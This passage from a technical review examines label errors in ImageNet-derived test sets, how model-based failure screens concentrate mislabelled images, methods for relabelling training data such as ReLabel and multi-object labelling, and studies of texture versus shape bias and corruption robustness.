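Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole image set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen, *f* is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. The formula is Bayes' rule. The share of wrong labels rises when *c* is larger than *f*, which happens when the screen removes a larger share of the correctly labelled images than of the wrongly labelled ones.

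For the 66-network screen, π is 11.1% (5,410 of 48,912 images) and *f* is 3.7% (1,833 of 48,912). About 61% of the 1,833 surviving images, or 1,118, have wrong labels, so *c* is about 21% (1,118 of 5,410). The other 715 are only 1.6% of the 43,502 correctly labelled images. A wrongly labelled image is therefore about 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

The screen removes four out of five wrongly labelled images because it drops an image as soon as one network predicts its label, and networks trained on ImageNet often reproduce its labelling errors. If the networks reproduced fewer of these errors, the screen would keep more wrongly labelled images.

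Researchers who look for label errors use nearly the same method. They flag images whose labels the models reject, then relabel or delete them. Guo ranked the images by the networks' average confidence in the label and kept the same share from the bottom as the strict failure screen had kept. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels, and most had also been kept by the screen. A strict failure screen detects label errors about as well as this ranking, but its user leaves the mislabeled images in the test set.

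The code and per-image results aren't public yet, so nobody else can check these figures in detail. But researchers can get the models and both sets of labels, so the central count should be easy to repeat.

### Where the fitted curve works and where it fails

The formula describes a screen after someone has counted its wrong labels. To predict the count, Guo needed a rule for how *c* changes with *f*. Across 462 screens of varying strictness, a power law fitted well:

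log *c* = *a* + β log *f*

Substituting this into the formula gives θ = π*e*ᵃ*f*^(β−1). With the fitted β of 0.53, halving the number of surviving images multiplies the share of wrong labels by about 1.4. Making a screen stricter by adding models had about the same effect as giving each model more random views of the image.

The curve's predictions were off by 2.4 points on average on 394 screens built from 36 models that weren't used to fit it. That is strong evidence that the curve isn't specific to the fitted models, though all of these screens used the same ImageNet images. The table gives replays of the published rules on the validation images and two screens on ImageNetV2. For both, Guo used versions of the curve fitted to each type of screen.

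| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 classes | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, all 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 32% | 28% |
| ImageNetV2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNetV2, all 66 networks fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

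The prediction was far off for ImageNet-A because that test set is limited to 200 classes. A network that can't answer with the other 800 classes makes fewer mistakes, so fewer images survive the screen. But the limit seems to remove correctly and wrongly labelled images at similar rates, so the screen looks stricter without being any better at picking out wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction was only 4 points off.

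The curve's error on ImageNetV2 is harder to interpret because the measured figure relies on the relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues. When two multimodal language models judged the same 726 surviving images instead, Guo's estimate was 53%, and the matching version of the curve had predicted 58%. The curve is therefore too low if the relabelling is right and too high if the models' judgments are.

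The evidence of an underestimate is clearer on CIFAR-10, a test set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of its labels disagree with most people's judgement, but 7 of the 13 images that passed one strict screen were mislabelled. Classifiers rarely get a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image wrong, so a strict screen collects mostly mislabelled images. The same may be starting to happen on ImageNet, where wrong labels account for 18% of AlexNet's mistakes on the validation images and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 networks. Anyone who screens images with today's best models will start with a larger share of wrong labels than the builders of 2019 did.

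### Audits of the published sets

Replaying a rule on ImageNet doesn't show how many errors the published sets contain, because their builders used other images and cleaned them by hand. For ImageNet-Hard, Guo could check about half the images directly, since they come from the ImageNet validation set. Of 5,464 such images with a definite ReImageNet verdict, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. The builders had already removed more than 2,000 doubtful images, and they estimated about half this rate of label noise for the whole set.

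For the rest of the set, Guo had one volunteer check 200 images without seeing any model's answer. Of the 143 images the volunteer could judge, 41% had wrong labels. The figure for ObjectNet's photographs was 66%, based on only 32 images. ObjectNet's labels record what people were asked to photograph, so some of these "errors" may be correctly labelled objects that nobody could recognise from the picture.

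The same volunteer checked 200 ImageNet-A images, marked 60 "unclear", and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than ImageNet's overall rate of 11.1%, so wrong labels are not measurably more common in ImageNet-A, although ImageNet's rate for the same 200 classes is lower, at 6.5%. The uncertainty is larger than the interval because of the unclear images. If all their labels were right, 7% of the sample would be wrongly labeled, and if all were wrong, 37% would be.

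Hand selection is the most likely reason ImageNet-A came out better. The students who chose its images needed a reason to keep each one, and they kept about one in eighteen of the shortlisted dragonfly images. ImageNet-Hard's reviewers started with every image that survived filtering and removed those that looked doubtful, so any error they missed stayed in the set. The two sets also drew on different photographs, so the comparison can't prove that the selection made the difference.

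### What correction does to the scores

A third of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, but scores changed little when Guo rescored the ImageNet half of the set, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. The best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain that could be due to chance, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

As with EVA-02 on ReImageNet, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The best model gained points on 26% of the images where it had been marked wrong, but lost points on 13% of the larger number where it had been marked right.

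If the new labels are added and the original label still counts as correct, the best model appears to gain 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. This overstates the effect because the method adds credit for correct answers without removing credit for wrong ones.

ImageNet-Hard's ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than its labels. The failures are much less informative, because about half of the best model's original errors are on images where no accepted answer is correct. Someone who studied those errors to learn what the model can't recognise would often be studying the benchmark's mistakes.

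Correcting the labels doesn't remove the disadvantage of the models used to select the images. ResNet-50 comes last among Guo's 103 models on ImageNet-A, behind even AlexNet, and ViT-3B scores zero on ImageNet-M, because each test set was built from images that the model had failed. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, which was screened with CLIP, correction moves CLIP only from 103rd place to 101st. The screening may also penalise models related to CLIP. The average effective robustness of 22 image-text models on that half is −12.5 points with the original answers and still −8.4 with the added ones. This shouldn't count as evidence that image-text models are fragile, because an image-text model had already failed these images.

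ImageNet-A also shows how quickly a screened set can lose its usefulness. On a sample of 600 of its images, the best of Guo's models scored 91.5% with the original labels. With around 10% of the labels wrong, a score that high leaves hardly any room to measure further progress.

### Label errors in other sets derived from ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum number of wrong labels in six sets that use ImageNet's classes. They ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 on each set and kept the images on which both gave the same answer. These two models tend to make different mistakes, so their shared answer is usually right. On ImageNet-A, the shared answer differs from the label on 14.80% of such images. On ImageNet images of the same classes, it differs from ReImageNet's corrected labels on only 2.57%. They attribute the excess to wrong labels:

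minimum number of wrong labels = (ε_set − ε_ImageNet) × *n*

where ε is the share of shared answers that differ from the label and *n* is the number of images in the set with a shared answer. For ImageNet-A this gives (0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541, or 433 images.

| Test set | Images | ε, this set | ε, ImageNet | Minimum wrong labels | Share of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 4.4% |
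| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet (ImageNet classes) | 18,574 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 | 2.2% |

CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds.

The calculation assumes that when the two models agree, they are wrong as often on the new set as on ImageNet. That is reasonable for ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's method, but doubtful for sets designed to be difficult, where the same background may mislead both models. Their shared mistakes would then count as label errors, and the "minimum" could be too high. It could also be far below the true rate, because the method finds no label errors among images on which the models disagree. For ImageNet-A, the volunteer's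 10% is at least compatible with a minimum of 5.8%.

### What a builder can do before release

The easiest precaution is to run the same screen on ImageNet's validation images, using all 1,000 classes, and count the wrong labels among the images it keeps. This takes no new annotation and can reveal a problem early, but the error rate may be different for the test builder's own images. A better estimate would come from a random sample of the builder's images that passed the screen, labelled by people who can't see the models' answers.

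Multimodal language models can't yet replace those people. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge the labels, and counted a label as wrong when both models rejected it. The models caught about two thirds of the errors the volunteer had found in the non-ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, but only one of 14 in ImageNet-A. A builder who wants to use such models needs to test them first on images of the same kind.

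An estimate alone doesn't improve the set, so the builder should then check every surviving image and keep only those with confirmed labels. Guo tried this on the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks get wrong. Only 444 passed, because both relabellings had to agree that the image showed the labelled class and nothing else. These were still hard, but much less so than the unchecked set. The 36 models that had no part in the screen averaged 44% on them, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the full validation set.

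Selecting images this way can leave a very small test set. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 networks got wrong, only 41 passed the check, too few to compare models with similar scores. A builder who wants a large, hard and correctly labelled set has to start with far more candidates, or use a less strict filter and accept easier images. Images with several right answers can stay in the set if the builder publishes all of those answers.

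## Training labels: removing errors and adding missing classes

Correcting test labels changes a model's score without changing the model itself. ImageNet's training and validation images were labelled in the same way, so probably a similar share of the training labels are wrong and many more leave out objects in the image. Nobody has relabelled all 1.28 million training images by hand. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that marking the presence or absence of 200 classes in 60,000 images would take 80 times as much work as naming one object in each of 150,000 images. Researchers have therefore used models to repair the training labels.

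A model can flag labels that look wrong so that researchers can delete those images. This removes errors but doesn't add missing labels, such as "power drill" for an image that shows both a hammer and a drill but is labelled only "hammer". To add them, a model can list every class in the image or label each region separately, which also records where each object is.

### How one label misleads a model in training

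A classifier gives each class *k* a score *z*ₖ. The usual training method turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and minimises the loss −log *p*ᵧ, where *y* is the labelled class:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the classes compete. Raising "hammer" lowers "power drill", even when the picture shows both. The sigmoid loss instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

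*q*ₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₖ)), loss = −Σₖ [*y*ₖ log *q*ₖ + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − *q*ₖ)]

Here *y*ₖ is 1 if the image has label *k* and 0 otherwise. A model can now predict both tools. But with one label per image, *y*ₖ is still 0 for the drill, so the loss penalises the model for recognising it until the missing label is added.

Models can partly make up for missing labels by learning from many similar images. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image with two correct classes that appears equally often under each label. The softmax loss is lowest when the model gives each class a probability of one half, so the model learns that both are present. This works only if similar images get different labels, which may not happen in cases like the pickelhaube.

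Random cropping makes single labels even less accurate. During training, the model usually sees a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each image's area, paired with the label of the whole image. Yun and colleagues drew 100 such crops from each validation image and found that 8% missed the labelled object entirely. In only 23.5% of cases did the crop and the box around the object share more than half of the area they covered together. This second figure overstates the problem, because a close-up of a dog's head is still correctly labelled "dog" but overlaps poorly with a box around the whole dog.

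Random crops still raise average accuracy, but *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that they lowered accuracy on 12.3% of classes compared with fixed central crops. "Cassette player" lost 22 points and "maillot" lost 21. The study found no pattern in the affected classes, but several of the worst affected overlap with another class. ImageNet has two classes for maillots and two for missiles, and pictures of cassette players often show a cassette. A change in training can shift a model's guess from one overlapping class to the other, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect worse recognition.

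### Deleting suspect images

Beyer and colleagues, who made the ReaL test labels, also tried cleaning the training set. They split it into ten equal parts, trained BiT-L on nine, and had it predict the labels of the tenth, repeating this until every image had a prediction. Holding images out matters because a model can memorise wrong labels it trains on. They then deleted every image whose label differed from BiT-L's prediction, which left about 90% of the set. Confident learning, which *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) still uses as its main baseline, relies on the same principle.

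They trained networks with each loss, both with and without the cleaning. The table shows the results after 900 epochs (passes through the training set).

| Training | ResNet-50, original labels | ResNet-50, ReaL | ResNet-152, original labels | ResNet-152, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all images | 75.9% | 81.6% | 77.1% | 82.3% |
| Sigmoid, all images | 76.9% | 82.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Softmax, cleaned images | 77.4% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
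| Sigmoid, cleaned images | 78.5% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 84.5% |

On the original labels, the sigmoid loss alone raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.0 point and cleaning alone raises it by 1.5. Together they add 2.6 points, about the sum of the two. For ResNet-152, the loss adds only 0.3 points and cleaning adds 1.9. A larger network can memorise more wrong labels, which may be why it benefits more from their removal.

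These gains look large partly because 900 epochs is too long for the unmodified method. The ordinary ResNet-50 did best after 270 epochs, with 76.9% on the original labels and 82.9% on ReaL, and did worse with longer training. Comparing each method's best result reduces the combined gain to 1.6 points on the original labels and 1.4 on ReaL. After 90 epochs, the gain is only 0.6 points on either set of labels. Cleaning and the sigmoid loss seem mainly to prevent the damage that wrong labels do in long training.

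The gain from the sigmoid loss may also be specific to ImageNet. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) found that this loss tied for the highest ImageNet accuracy of those it compared. But as the paper's title suggests, losses that raise ImageNet accuracy can produce features that are less useful for other tasks.

Yun and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the cleaned set when they trained ResNet-50 on it for 300 epochs with their own settings and the softmax loss. Deleting images raised the model's accuracy on the original labels from 77.5% to 78.1%, but did not make it better at naming what is in the picture. ReaL accuracy stayed at 83.6%, and accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 65.2% to 64.9%.

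One likely reason is that the deletion removed many good images. BiT-L's predictions differ from the original label on about 12% of validation images, and BiT-L is wrong on some of them. Guo found that wrong labels account for less than half of even a strong network's apparent mistakes. If the same was true of BiT-L on the training images, more than half of the deleted images had correct labels, and many would have been unusual or cluttered pictures that a model could learn from.

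### ReLabel: a label for every crop

Yun and colleagues replaced the labels instead of deleting images. Their method, ReLabel, uses EfficientNet-L2, the Noisy Student network that had outscored the original labels on ReaL. This network normally computes features for each part of a picture, averages them, and then scores the 1,000 classes. Without the averaging, it scores the classes separately for each cell of a 15 × 15 grid. Yun and colleagues call these scores a label map. Storing all the scores would take about a terabyte, so they kept only the top five classes, which reduced the storage to 10 gigabytes.

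During training, a step called LabelPooling looks up the part of the map that a random crop covers. If *L*(*h*, *w*) is the list of class scores in one cell and *R* is the set of cells in the crop, the target is

*t* = softmax(average of *L*(*h*, *w*) over *R*)

and the student network minimises −Σₖ *t*ₖ log *p*ₖ. In a picture of an ox by a barn, a crop of the barn gets mostly "barn". When a crop misses the labelled object, the target's highest probability averages below 0.6, so the student gets a weaker signal instead of a confidently wrong one.

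ReLabel raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9% on the original labels and from 83.6% to 85.0% on ReaL. The gains on the original labels ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points across eight networks. To find out what produced the gain, Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on simpler versions of the machine-generated labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy on original labels |
|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% |
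| Machine, one per image | 77.5% |
| Machine, several per image | 78.5% |
| Machine, one per crop | 78.4% |
| Machine, several per crop (ReLabel) | 78.9% |

Replacing each original label with a single machine label brought no gain. This suggests that the machine either corrected few wrong labels or introduced about as much error as it removed. The benefit came from allowing several labels per image and matching them to each crop.

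It is less clear that the multiple labels help by naming missing objects, because they are probabilities and so also contain information about which classes look alike. Knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's output, works partly by passing on this information. Yun and colleagues describe ReLabel as an efficient kind of distillation, since it runs the teacher once per image instead of once per crop. Distillation from EfficientNet-B7, another strong network, reached about the same accuracy as ReLabel but took 78 GPU-days instead of 13.6.

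The evidence for fitting labels to the crop is stronger, because one experiment used no teacher. It used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined every object of 80 kinds. The results were reported as mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model ranks images that contain a class above those that don't. ResNet-50 reached 69.0 mAP when trained on human labels for the whole image, and 73.2 when those labels were limited to what each crop showed. The effect is probably smaller on ImageNet, whose pictures are less crowded.

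### Finding the other objects

ReLabel still makes the classes in a crop share a total probability of 1, and it doesn't list the objects in an image. Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet’s Multi-Object Nature*, produced such a list for the whole training set without human annotators, in four steps:

1. A method called MaskCut looks for objects. It uses features from DINO models, which learned from images without labels, and groups patches of the picture with similar features. After finding one object it hides those patches and looks for the next.
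2. ReLabel's maps select the regions that fit the image's original label. A region passes if the map gives that label a probability above 75%.
3. A small network learns to name the selected regions from their DINO features, with the original label as the target.
4. This network, the labeller, names every region that MaskCut found, including those that failed the selection.

The selection is meant to keep the labeller from learning to apply a picture's label to everything in it. If every region in a picture of a pug were labelled "pug", the labeller would learn to give that label to a park bench in the background too.

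For training, each class gets the highest probability that any region received, and the original label gets 1:

*t*ₖ = max(*y*ₖ, maxᵢ *p*ᵢₖ)

where *p*ᵢₖ is the labeller's probability for class *k* in region *i*. Taking the maximum means that the method can add a class but never removes a wrong original label. Counting only probabilities of at least one half, 20.5% of the training images have two or more labels. That lies between ReaL's and ReImageNet's figures for the validation images.

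For the supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, a doctoral student checked the labeller's output on 250 validation images. In the 50 images where it had added labels to ReaL's, 74% of the added labels were correct. The most common mistake was to give an object outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes the label of a similar class, such as "teddy bear" for another stuffed toy. The labeller also gives each region only one label, so it labels a computer "laptop" or "notebook" but not both.

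Chen and colleagues then trained five networks on the new labels. They used the sigmoid loss with both the new and the ordinary labels, so the change of loss doesn't explain the difference in results. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the earlier methods for comparison. The COCO column shows the change in mAP after further training on COCO.

| New training labels | Network | Original labels | ReaL | ImageNetV2 | COCO |
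|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues' cleaned set, as tested by Yun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 | – |
| ReLabel | ResNet-50 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.1 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-101 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-small | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +4.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-base | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
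| Chen and colleagues | ViT-large | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.6 |

The two largest networks got worse on the original labels but better on ReaL, as one would expect if they had stopped predicting which of several correct names ImageNet uses. They also gained less on ReaL than the smaller networks. At a higher image resolution, ViT-large gained nothing on ReaL and lost 0.7 points on the original labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that large networks may need different training settings. Large networks may also have already learned more of the missing classes without the added labels.

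The new labels are only slightly better than ReLabel's for ResNet-50. The model reaches 85.6% on ReaL with Chen and colleagues' labels and 85.0% with ReLabel's, but the two training recipes differ. When Chen and colleagues applied ReLabel's scores to their own object regions and used the same recipe for both, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

### Better recognition or closer agreement with the test

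A model trained on several labels per image may do better on ReaL only because its training labels now resemble ReaL's, so results on other photographs are better evidence of improved recognition. All five of Chen and colleagues' networks improved on COCO, which can't be explained by their learning how ImageNet is labelled. But COCO also tests whether a network can identify every object in a picture, which favours networks trained to do this. ReLabel's gains on tasks with a single answer were mostly small. They were below half a point on four of five sets of similar classes, such as breeds of pet or models of car, although accuracy on types of aircraft rose by 3.8 points.

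These label changes add little robustness to shifted images. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a gain of 1 point on the original images predicts a gain of about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. Chen and colleagues' networks exceed that prediction by 0 to 0.8 points and ReLabel exceeds it by about 0.5, while the cleaned set falls short by about 1, but standard models differ from the line by as much. Errors in the test labels can also distort effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what such a line predicts. When Guo corrected ImageNet-Hard's labels, the average effective robustness of the same 22 image-text models rose from −3.7 points to +2.1.

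Beyer and colleagues measured their networks only on the original validation images, and Chen and colleagues report results on only one shifted set, ImageNetV2. Yun and colleagues tested their method, ReLabel, more widely. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 4.9% to 7.1%, but this is weak evidence because that set consists of images that other ResNet-50s got wrong. Accuracy barely changed on images with computer-made corruptions such as noise and blur, from 27.9% to 28.1%. The clearest gain was on pictures with backgrounds chosen to mislead the model, from 25.9% to 34.6%. This fits the way ReLabel works, since it no longer trains the model to label a crop of grass as a sheepdog.

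### Errors that pass from annotator to student

A student model can learn the mistakes of the model that labels its training data. When Yun and colleagues used EfficientNet-B1, a weaker annotator, ResNet-50 reached only 76.1%, less than with the original labels. Labels from EfficientNet-L2 improved the student, so they did more good than harm overall. But an average gain can hide the annotator's consistent errors, which a student is most likely to copy because scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many images.

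EfficientNet-L2 is poorly suited to finding ImageNet's errors because it had trained on the same images and labels that Yun and colleagues used it to correct. It may have memorised many of the wrong labels, which would help explain why its single labels were no better than the originals. Beyer and colleagues held images out of training to avoid this, but doing so solves only part of the problem. If most training images labelled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets, as in the validation set, any model trained on nine tenths of the images to label the rest will learn the same mistake.

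Chen and colleagues' method is partly protected from wrong labels, because its DINO features are trained without labels and the labeller built on them is too small to memorise much. But the method uses ReLabel's maps, which EfficientNet-L2 produces, to select the regions the labeller trains on, so a wrong label can still get through if EfficientNet-L2 predicts it too. Chen and colleagues found that the maps sometimes assign the image's label with high confidence to a region that doesn't show the object.

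Their human check can't measure how often such errors survive, because it used validation images, which the labeller hadn't trained on. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by having people label a few thousand random training images without seeing any model's prediction, then counting how many wrong labels each method corrects, keeps or adds.

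## Textures and corruptions: altering the training images

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of the training images, whereas repairing labels leaves the images unchanged. Cropping and mirroring are standard alterations. Researchers have also tried much stronger ones, such as redrawing each photograph in the style of a painting, because a model can't learn to depend on a cue that the alterations keep destroying.

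### Texture bias, shape bias and corruption robustness

Texture is a surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin, that looks much the same throughout. Shape is the set of contours that give an object its form. The distinction depends on scale, so a picture filled with rows of bottles can count as a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

A model has a texture bias if it tends to go by texture when texture and shape suggest different classes, and a shape bias if it tends to go by shape. Researchers usually measure this on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. If *n*ₛ answers match the shape and *n*ₜ match the texture, then

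shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

Answers that match neither don't count.

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy across many kinds of image degradation, such as noise, blur or bad weather. Adversarial robustness concerns the most harmful tiny change an attacker could find for that particular model.

A shape bias doesn't guarantee corruption robustness, since fog can hide an object's outline as well as its surface. Much of the case for altering textures depends on whether the two usually go together, which is an empirical question.

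### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of corruption robustness. ImageNet-C uses programs to apply 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness, contrast, fine geometry, resolution and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable, so every image has 75 corrupted versions.

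A plain average of the errors would give the most weight to the most destructive corruptions. To even this out, the benchmark divides a model's errors by AlexNet's on the same images. With *E*(*s*, *c*) for the top-1 error on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better.

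The following example uses invented error rates and two corruptions instead of 15. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of the clean images wrong and a newer model gets 20% wrong.

| Error at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fog | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Newer model, fog | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 280 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 42% | 46% | 50% | 54% | 58% | 250 |
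| Newer model, brightness | 23% | 26% | 30% | 34% | 37% | 150 |

The newer model's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%, for fog and 150/250, or 60%, for brightness. Its mCE is therefore 70.

Much of this improvement comes from the newer model's lower error on clean images. The relative mCE subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing, so it compares how much accuracy the two models lose. For fog this gives (280 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 120%, and for brightness (150 − 100)/(250 − 200), or 100%. The relative mCE is the average of the two, 110, so the newer model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images but loses more accuracy on average when images are corrupted.

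Real networks of the time showed this pattern. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. That is a little harsh, because a model that starts with higher accuracy has more accuracy to lose. But accuracy on clean images clearly doesn't fully explain differences in mCE, since DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images and still had a lower mCE, 73.4.

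ImageNet-C measures robustness to unfamiliar corruptions only if the model wasn't trained on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and supply four others for tuning a method. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. Their rule allows training on different distortions, such as uniform noise, but uniform noise looks a lot like the Gaussian noise in the test. A method can therefore follow the rule and still train on images similar to some of the test images.

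The choice of corruptions also limits what the score covers. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects, all of which are common in photographs.

### Stylized-ImageNet

The best-known attempt to change which cues a network uses is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested people and four networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, using 16 everyday classes. In one example of this kind of image, a cat repainted with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified the cat as an Indian elephant. When people named one of the two classes, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and AlexNet, the most shape-biased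 of the four networks, 42.9%.

They suspected that models learn this tendency from ImageNet because local patterns are enough to do well on it. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image, with no information about how the patches fit together. A BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of the validation images.

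To make local patterns useless, the team built a repainted copy of the training set called Stylized-ImageNet:

1. Take a training image and pick one of 79,434 paintings at random.
2. Use a fast style-transfer program, AdaIN, to redraw the image in the painting's style. The large outlines mostly survive, while brushwork replaces the original surfaces.
3. Keep the original label, and repeat for the next image with a new painting.

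The style of the painting is unrelated to the class, so relying on it doesn't help a model classify the image. The 9 × 9 BagNet reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on the repainted images, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The table shows how different training sets affected ResNet-50's performance. In the Pascal VOC benchmark, a program has to find objects and draw boxes around them.

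| Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C | Detection score on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | – | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | – | 75.1 |

Training on both sets lowered the mCE by 7.4, so the network made roughly a tenth fewer errors on corrupted images, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 points. Accuracy improved strongly on all 15 corruptions except zoom blur and brightness. None of the 15 was in the training data.

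The gain was modest for the time. ResNeXt-50, a related network trained on ordinary images, had an mCE of 68.2 and was also more accurate on clean images.

The last row is less impressive than it looks because its network was trained for longer than the one in the first row. It made 45 passes through the combined set, which is twice the size of ImageNet, and then 60 more through the ordinary images. The network in the first row was a standard download with no extra training. Longer training alone might account for the 0.6-point gain on clean images, and perhaps for some of the gain in detection.

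Geirhos and colleagues explain the results by arguing that networks rely on texture, and that stylising the training images removes this cue, so the networks have to use shape instead. On their account, a network that uses shape should be more robust because noise and weather disturb surfaces more than outlines. The lower mCE is consistent with this explanation but also with others, so each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

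### Do ordinary networks rely on texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the design of the cue-conflict test favoured the result it gave. The test's "texture" often includes colours and recognisable pieces of an object, such as parts of a chair's outline. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

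They also argue that the test does not measure how much a network needs texture, since a network that goes by texture when the cues conflict may still do fine without it. To measure how much a network needs each cue, they removed one cue at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy.

They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt smaller contours. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives each one's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

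| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when images had little texture, but lost most of it when the small contours were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts.

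The comparison has a weakness, though, because the alterations differ in strength. In the team's measurements, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably do worse on the shuffled images. The team reports similar patterns with a Gaussian blur, which left 35% of the texture, so the difference in strength may not explain everything. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, which may cause errors unrelated to the missing shape.

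The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the overall outline was in pieces, so it doesn't need the outline much, as Geirhos and colleagues claimed. But if it recognised objects only by surface patterns such as fur and skin, it should have done much better on the 6 × 6 shuffle, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide and leave those patterns intact. It seems to use features larger than a patch of fur and smaller than a whole cat, which could be called large textures or small shapes. Either way, the strong claim that ordinary networks use only texture looks wrong.

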